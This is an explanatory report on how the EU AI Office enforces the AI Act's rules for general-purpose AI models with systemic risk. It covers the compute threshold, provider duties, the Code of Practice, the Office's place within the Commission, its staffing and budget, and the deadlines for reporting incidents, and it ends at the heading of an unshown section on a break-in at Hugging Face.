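# The EU AI Office and its enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

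## Which AI models the rules cover and what their providers must do

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. It supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its powers come from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act dates from June 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand information from these companies, test their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The Act places the heaviest duties on the makers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

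### Why the Act regulates models separately

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, or finished products, and classifies them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. The other two cover systems with limited risk and systems with little or none. This classification works well enough when a product has a recognisable purpose.

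The same large language model can be used in a recruitment tool, a coding assistant and a homework app, each from a different firm, and often none of those firms trained it. The recruitment company can test its own product, but it depends on the model's maker to learn what went into the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules gives this dependence as one reason for putting duties on the maker, because firms that build on a model need to know its capabilities and limits to meet their own obligations. The FAQ also notes that training data may include copyrighted work and that some models may pose risks to the EU market as a whole. Firms that only build products on a model are badly placed to deal with either problem.

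### The definitions

Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, so American and Chinese developers are providers once they offer a model in the EU.

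"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include downloads and access through a programming interface, a cloud service or an app with the model inside. Even internal use can count, if the model is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used guide to the Act, thinks the rules could also cover a company that sells its model only outside the EU, if the buyer builds it into a product and brings that product to the EU. The institute bases this on Recital 97 (part of the Act's explanatory preamble), which applies the rules to models that form part of a system, but concedes that this remains to be confirmed in practice.

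A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Nobody can measure significant generality directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy: a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model above this threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

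Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A firm that does cross the threshold has to document only the changes it made and the new data it used.

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. On this wording, harm that an older, weaker model could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however common it becomes. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through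 the products built on the model. The European Commission gives loss of control over a model as one example of systemic risk.

The Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, but this exclusion does not mention models. The Act also excludes models whose sole purpose is scientific research.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, which avoids the need to test every model on the market.

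A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Developers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. The six comes from the way training works. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and then about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens the sum is:

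6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text would take about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. The threshold in Article 51 applies to cumulative compute, so any training after the main run adds to the total.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass, whichever is earlier. A developer normally chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training begins, and can quickly calculate from these whether the model will pass. In many cases, the provider will therefore have to notify the Commission while the model is still in training. If the provider does not do so and the Commission learns of the model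 another way, the Commission may still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. One argument the European Commission accepts is that the model used a lot of compute but still doesn't match the most advanced models. Filing an argument doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

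The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive under those criteria. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons, and may ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

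The compute threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, and a provider can calculate a model's compute in advance, which no capability test allows. But a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate way to identify models with high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines those capabilities by the current frontier, which moves every few months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the coming months. He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, yet the amended text of July 2026 keeps the original figure.

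The class will probably fill up with models well behind the leaders. Their providers can use the rebuttal procedure to get them out, but only one at a time, and each case takes up the Office's attention. By contrast, a small, unusually capable model below the threshold is included only if somebody notices it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal Commission document that moved further rules on the designation criteria down the list of priorities for the year. The Commission can still designate models under Annex XIII, but it will have less detailed criteria to cite if a provider objects.

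### What providers must do

Article 53 sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the Office on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, training, test results and energy consumption, among other things. The provider must also give a second set of documents, unprompted, to the firms that build on its model, so that they understand what the model can and can't do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using the Office's template.

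This last duty is the easiest for outsiders to check. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a report by the AI Accountability Lab research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 20 summaries missing around the time enforcement began. One was for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, although its sibling GPT 5.6 Luna had a summary. The lab says this might be lawful if Sol is built on Luna and doesn't differ enough to need its own. Some of the 20 cases may therefore be disputes about what counts as a separate model, so they are better treated as questions for the Office than as proven breaches.

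A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers to the Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the Office why.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative, as long as they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, and do not make money from the licence. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

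For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise while the model is still in development.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
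- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment, so its wording excludes near misses.

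These articles don't require a provider to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The provider notifies the Commission, does its own assessment and releases the model, and the Office checks afterwards. The articles also don't define how much mitigation is enough or what cybersecurity is adequate for a model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

### The Code of Practice

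The voluntary Code of Practice is meant to fill in that detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and civil society, amid a good deal of lobbying, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation, and the Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. Both are for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models, and it describes how to manage those risks, including what to report to the Office.

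The Code's commitments are much more detailed than the Act. Commitment 8, for instance, covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. This one commitment needed a separate legal analysis and a checklist fifteen months after the Code was published, which suggests that signatories still have to work out what parts of the Code require.

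A provider that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. This is weaker than a legal safe harbour because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, a code of practice does not create a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, only a European harmonised standard can do that. In practice, signing makes dealing with the Commission easier, because it has announced that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that do not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and persuade the Commission that these are good enough.

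In early September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) had reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign a year earlier, and the current list includes no explanation for the difference. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. According to TechInformed, xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach".

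Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice at all. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and contains measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Even if he is right that some measures go beyond the Act, refusing to sign frees Meta only from those measures, and Articles 53 and 55 of the Act still apply to it exactly as they apply to Google.

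TechInformed also noticed that the first list had no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list of September 2026. The Commission nonetheless maintains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed. That is fair for the leading American and European developers. But the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the systemic-risk class the Code covers, because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only a small number of providers. Some of the companies that have not signed offer models that anyone can download, and these are the hardest to withdraw once they are in circulation.

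### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market on or after that date. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

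The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not move the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed this in August, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) repeated it in November. Models released before August 2025 therefore remain exempt for another year, and one company may have two models on sale with only the newer one under the rules. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to assess each model separately and document their reasoning. Because developers replace their leading models within months, the exemption mostly covers models they have since replaced, though an open model from before August 2025 may well still be running in many products.

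## The Office's legal status, place in the Commission and staff

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, while the AI Act was still going through the European Parliament. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was an act of internal organisation, so neither the Parliament nor the member states had to approve it. The Office became part of the administrative structure of DG CNECT, the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and works under that department's annual management plan, according to the law firm Hunton's note on the decision, *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. The decision was not meant to affect the powers of national authorities or other EU bodies.

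The AI Office is Directorate A of DG CNECT, the Commission directorate-general that also deals with telecoms, cybersecurity and online platforms. A directorate-general is roughly the Commission's equivalent of a ministry.

### In law, the Office is the Commission

Article 3(47) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines the Office as a function that the Commission performs, which includes helping to supervise AI systems and general-purpose models and playing a part in AI governance. It also treats any reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. The Office therefore has no legal personality and no powers of its own. It can't own property or appear in court, and a provider that wants to challenge one of its demands as unlawful has to sue the Commission.

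The articles on models use "the Commission" and "the AI Office" almost interchangeably. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate models, and Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines, but the same institution holds all three powers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page also mixes the two names, describing the Office as enforcing the rules for models under powers that the Act gives to the Commission. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) is more exact and describes the Commission as acting "through" its AI Office.

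Unlike the AI Office, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has legal personality, its own budget and an executive director who answers to a management board on which the member states hold most of the seats. Only a new EU law can change ENISA's tasks, whereas the Commission can reorganise the AI Office by itself.

Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of models to the Office, but without prejudice to the Commission's powers to organise its own services. The Commission could therefore move the Office to another directorate-general, or merge it with the teams that police online platforms, without changing who holds the legal powers. Whether the Office's place within the Commission compromises enforcement is disputed.

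### How a decision moves up the Commission

Two of the Office's units do the enforcement work. Unit A.3, AI Safety, looks at how the providers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Unit A.2, Regulation and Compliance, covers the Act more broadly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for new enforcement staff in both units, describes case teams that mix technical and legal staff. Technology specialists run model evaluations and analyse possible infringements alongside the lawyers. Operations specialists track each provider's correspondence and flag missed deadlines, and paralegals manage the case files.

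The decision to fine a provider, for example for releasing a model without properly assessing its systemic risks, belongs to the College, the body of all 27 Commissioners. The case team's draft decision first goes to the heads of the units, then to the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, and then to the director-general, the most senior official in DG CNECT. Other departments with an interest in the matter and the Commission's Legal Service also comment on the draft. After these civil servants, the first politician in the chain is Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President responsible for technological sovereignty, who cannot fine a company on her own authority. The College usually agrees without voting, but when it votes, a decision needs a majority of its members, which is 14 votes.

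The Commission's rules of procedure don't require the College to debate every letter that the Office sends, which would be impractical. Under the written procedure, all Commissioners receive a draft, and it passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The College can also empower a single Commissioner to take management or administrative measures in its name, or delegate such measures to a director-general.

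The Court of Justice has set limits on how far the College of Commissioners can delegate its powers in competition law, where the Commission has investigated and fined companies for decades. In a 1986 judgment in a case brought by AKZO, a chemicals company, the Court accepted that a single Commissioner could order an investigation of a company, because such an order is a measure of inquiry and so a matter of management. In a 1994 judgment on a cartel of plastics makers, it took a stricter view of final decisions, holding that a company facing a finding of infringement and a fine is entitled to know that the College itself adopted both the decision and its reasoning.

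The AI Act doesn't list which decisions the College must take itself and which it can leave to officials. If the competition cases are a guide, and there is no obvious reason they shouldn't be, the College must take any decision that finds a breach or imposes a fine. It would very probably also have to take any decision to order a model's withdrawal from the market, since that could cost a provider far more than a fine. The College can delegate requests for information to Virkkunen or the director-general, because these are measures of inquiry. It can probably also delegate preliminary findings, the Commission's written statement of suspected breaches, because they don't bind the provider.

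This split affects how quickly the Office can act. A case team that needs documents from a provider may only have to persuade its own superiors, while a team that wants to impose a fine needs the Commissioners for trade, industry and all the other portfolios to agree, or at least not to object.

### The six units

Four of the Office's six units work mainly on tasks other than enforcement. When the Office opened in June 2024, it had five units, which Akin's *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* lists as Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI for Societal Good, and AI Innovation and Policy Coordination. The Commission has since added a sixth, for AI in Health and Life Science. A lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs work alongside the units.

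The Excellence unit supports research in AI and robotics. The Innovation unit coordinates the EU's wider AI policy and encourages companies and public bodies to use AI. The other two units promote AI in particular fields, such as medicine. Together, these units serve several programmes that the European Commission lists on the Office's page. The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 aims to turn European research and traditional industries into what the Commission calls accelerators for AI. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aims to raise adoption, particularly among small and medium-sized firms. GenAI4EU supports new applications of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.

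The Office also runs the AI Pact, under which businesses voluntarily prepare for the Act and share what they have learnt, and it represents the EU's approach to AI abroad. A European developer may therefore deal with the Office first as a promoter of European AI and later as an investigator. Separate units handle the two roles, but they have the same director and share one management plan and one pool of posts, which the director divides between them.

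### What Article 88 reserves to the Commission

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, so no national authority can fine OpenAI or Mistral AI under that chapter for a missing copyright policy or a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Office had begun enforcing the Act together with national authorities, which is true of the Act as a whole but not of this chapter.

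*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the main argument for making the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose AI models. The EU's data protection law relies on 27 national systems of enforcement, and critics have accused some of the national authorities of inconsistency and of lacking resources. A single enforcer avoids that problem, but if the Commission is slow, no other authority can take up the case.

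National authorities remain responsible for most AI systems. If a German start-up builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, for instance, the German authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. A third supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the systems that the EU's own institutions use, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

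A national authority may need to know how a model works before it can judge a high-risk product built on it. Under the Act, if the authority can't get that information from the provider, it can ask the Office, which must obtain it. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model where this is necessary for the authority's own work.

### What the Omnibus added

Under the original Act, the Office could also supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, greatly expanded this responsibility. The new Article 75 makes the Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems, so national authorities can no longer supervise them in parallel.

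The first group contains systems that run on a model from the same provider or another company in its corporate group, so a developer can't avoid the Office by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The second group contains any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Office supervises systems in this group regardless of who made the model, so if a designated shopping site adds an assistant built on another firm's model, the Office supervises the assistant.

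Article 75 makes four exceptions to the first group, and in each the national authorities keep the job:

- AI systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply or road traffic
- certain systems provided by financial institutions or by police and border authorities
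- systems used in the administration of justice

Most of these areas have specialised national supervisors. A bank's regulator, for example, already knows the bank, while the Office has no particular expertise in braking systems or court procedure. The exceptions do not apply to the second group.

The exclusive competence covers the providers of these systems, but covers firms that use them only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. A hospital or employer that uses ChatGPT remains under its national authority. The same product can therefore have two supervisors, one for how OpenAI built it and another for how a customer uses it.

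For these systems, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that checks products such as toys and machinery. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices for the length of an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't question whether the inspection is necessary. Articles 91 to 93, which govern models, contain no right to enter premises. So the Office could search a provider's Dublin office when investigating its chatbot, but those articles would not let it do so when investigating the underlying model. Information from such a search may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include the rules on models, so on the face of it the Office could also use the documents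 in a case about the model.

The Omnibus gives member states some influence in return. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act, or explain why it won't. The Office must also warn the country's national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system there.

Large platforms already have to assess their risks under the Digital Services Act, and the recitals of the Omnibus make those assessments and audits the starting point for AI inside a platform. The staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the Office for its opinion, and the two teams are supposed to coordinate. But although both teams work in DG CNECT, each can use information the other collected under its own law only if the company agrees.

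For now, the Office's work on systems mostly concerns the banned practices and the new transparency rules, which require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. On 2 December 2026, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material will add to this work. The work will grow most a year later, when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply. The Office will then also receive reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. If such a system needs an outside assessment before release, the Office is responsible for the assessment, but approved testing bodies will carry it out and the provider will pay for it. The Office may also run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies can test new systems under supervision before release.

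### How many people work there

Published figures for the Office's size differ, largely because some count the whole Office and others count one or two units.

Akin reported that the whole Office had a team of 140 when it opened in 2024. This was probably the planned size, because the Office was still smaller more than a year later. In the autumn of 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the staff at more than 125 and reported a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In early August, the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* in Dagens PS quoted a Commission official's figure of about 145.

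The Commission's page on the Office still listed "more than 125" staff after May 2026. This is consistent with Virkkunen's figure of 145 but is probably out of date. On these figures, the Office grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and August 2026, although it had planned to add 35 in a few months.

The staff figures for AI Safety, the unit that deals with systemic risk, are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen said in June that the unit had over 40 staff. At the end of July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in what the report called the evaluation unit. Tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gave unit A.3 37 officials. The AI researcher Touzet, cited in Dagens PS, estimated that about 35 people work on the most powerful models. None of these reports explains the difference.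 Some staff may have left between June and July, or Virkkunen may have counted contractors, seconded experts or assistants whom the newspapers left out. The evidence supports only a range of about 35 to a little over 40.

Politis puts the combined staff of the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit at 71 in the same week. If AI Safety had 36 or 37 of them, Regulation and Compliance had about 35. Roughly half of the Office's 145 people therefore worked in the two enforcement units when its powers took effect. The rest worked in the other four units or in management.

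For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, which studies advanced AI but enforces no law, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

### Two long vacancies

The Office had no permanent head of AI Safety for its first year and a half, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 19 December 2025). Sioli ran the unit herself during that time while also directing the whole Office, according to tportal. In the same period, the Office oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice, and the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply.

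Delescluse, who was appointed in January 2026 according to tportal, is a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funds. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. His policy background is still useful, because the head of unit has to get drafts through the hierarchy described above, and someone who has spent two decades on digital policy will know how to do that. But the technical judgement has to come from the staff below him and from the lead scientific adviser.

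The Office took even longer to find its scientific adviser. The deadline for applications passed in December 2024, and a year later Bertuzzi reported that the post was still empty. Politis reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, by the end of July 2026. This was shortly before the Office's enforcement powers began, so the Office had spent its whole preparatory period without a scientific adviser.

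The Commission had more success in hiring technical specialists at lower levels. Transformer reports that it recruited 27 of them in two rounds in March and July 2024. The first member of the AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. Keeping such specialists has been harder. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has already left, according to tportal. Transformer found that at least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute during 2025.

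### Pay, contracts and budget

Salaries in the Office's 2025 job advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. This is good pay compared with universities or national civil services, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales give it little room to respond, whereas the UK institute can pay above normal civil service rates.

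Pay is not the only obstacle to recruitment. Transformer reports that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes American and British specialists unless they also hold EU citizenship. There is also informal pressure to balance staff nationalities across the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any rule requires this balance and attributes the pressure to an "implicit political desire". Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that Europe has few such specialists and that many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

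The new recruitment round keeps most of these conditions. In the summer of 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 posts for the two enforcement units, to be filled during 2027. The recruits will be contract agents, a category of temporary staff. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six years. All the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

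The Commission stores applicants' expressions of interest in a database, searches it when a post becomes vacant, and may then invite the best matches to tests and interviews. Candidates also have to register in a separate database run by the EU's personnel selection office. Someone who already has an offer from an AI company would probably not wait for this process without a strong sense of public duty.

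AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. This is so close to 40 that AP may well have meant the same posts. If so, the new staff announced just before the start of enforcement will not begin work until 2027.

These contracts also fit poorly with the law the EU had just passed. Under Recital 29 of the Omnibus, the Commission should give the Office enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise. Recitals aren't binding, however, and the binding provision, a new paragraph in Article 64, is vaguer. It entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, which leaves the amount to the annual negotiations over the EU budget. The Commission can hire faster on temporary contracts than through its recruitment competitions for permanent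 officials. But a large competition case can take more than six years from the first request for documents to the last appeal, and if an AI case took that long, the contracts of all the contract agents who started on it would expire before it ended.

The Office has no independent income. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, gives its budget as €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million with which the UK institute began. Fines go into the general EU budget. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee for their supervision, but the AI Act has no such fee for model providers. The Omnibus allows the Office to recover the cost of an investigation only when an AI system under its supervision is found to break the rules, and this does not extend to investigations of models.

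### The case for 160 supervisors

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, has recommended that the Commission have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports its finding that the Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the work ahead. He adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases, and that the new systems under Article 75 will take up time the Office could otherwise spend on models.

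Others have arrived at similar numbers. Touzet thinks supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues that extra money won't be enough without competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. The latest call offers one-year contracts, which are not secure.

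Nobody can work out the right number of staff from first principles, and advocates of strict enforcement have a reason to give high estimates. But the estimates are several times the present size of the AI Safety unit, so the argument for a larger staff doesn't depend on whether the correct figure is 150 or 200.

The Commission has responded to general concerns about capacity, but its response did not include a target for 2030. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after revelations about Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen cited the Office's headcount in the June reply, along with the technical backgrounds of most AI Safety staff, particularly in cybersecurity. ENISA also supports DG CNECT, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. Virkkunen added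 that from August providers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

This is a reasonable answer to whether the Office has any competent people, but a weaker one to whether it has enough, because someone has to read the documents it has the power to demand. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people, still short of Pour Demain's figure of 160. The comparison understates the shortfall, because that figure covers only the supervision of models, while Regulation and Compliance also has to deal with the rest of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, just as the last of the new recruits are due to arrive.

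## How the Office obtains information from providers

The company that makes a model holds almost all the information the Office needs about it. Officials can't see the training runs, test results or logs of the model's recent activity unless the company shares them. Since August 2026 they have been able to demand this material, but much of what they read still arrives without a formal demand.

### Routine reports under the Code

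A company that has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a safety framework describing how it looks for systemic risks in its models, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. After notifying the Commission that a model has passed the compute threshold, the company has four weeks to finalise the framework, and then five business days to send it to the Office. It must review the framework at least once a year.

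Each model also needs its own report, with the evaluation results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company must give this report to the Office by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith but can't finish in time, it may take up to 15 more business days after sending an interim version. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also update the report when it learns something that undermines its reasoning, for example that users have found a reliable way around the safeguards. The Office receives both documents without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary.

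The Office can use these reports to compare how several companies test for the same risk, which hardly anyone outside the companies can do. But the companies assess themselves, and a report may reach the Office on the day the model is released. In that case, people in the EU will already be using the model by the time an official asks about a gap in the report.

Companies that have not signed the Code have made none of these commitments. Meta, for example, must keep technical documentation for its models, but under Article 53 it has to give that documentation to the Office only on request. The power to make formal requests therefore matters most for the companies that refused to sign.

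### Serious incidents

All providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the Code. The Act doesn't translate this into days. The Code does, and the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
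- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations

The period for sending the first report on an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. The report must cover what happened, which model was involved, what harm followed and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It then has 60 days to send a final report.

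The Act's definition of a serious incident does not include the cybersecurity category. Signatories of the Code have therefore promised to report break-ins that the Act, read strictly, might not cover. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it must report the hacking of another firm only if that firm's property was seriously damaged.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

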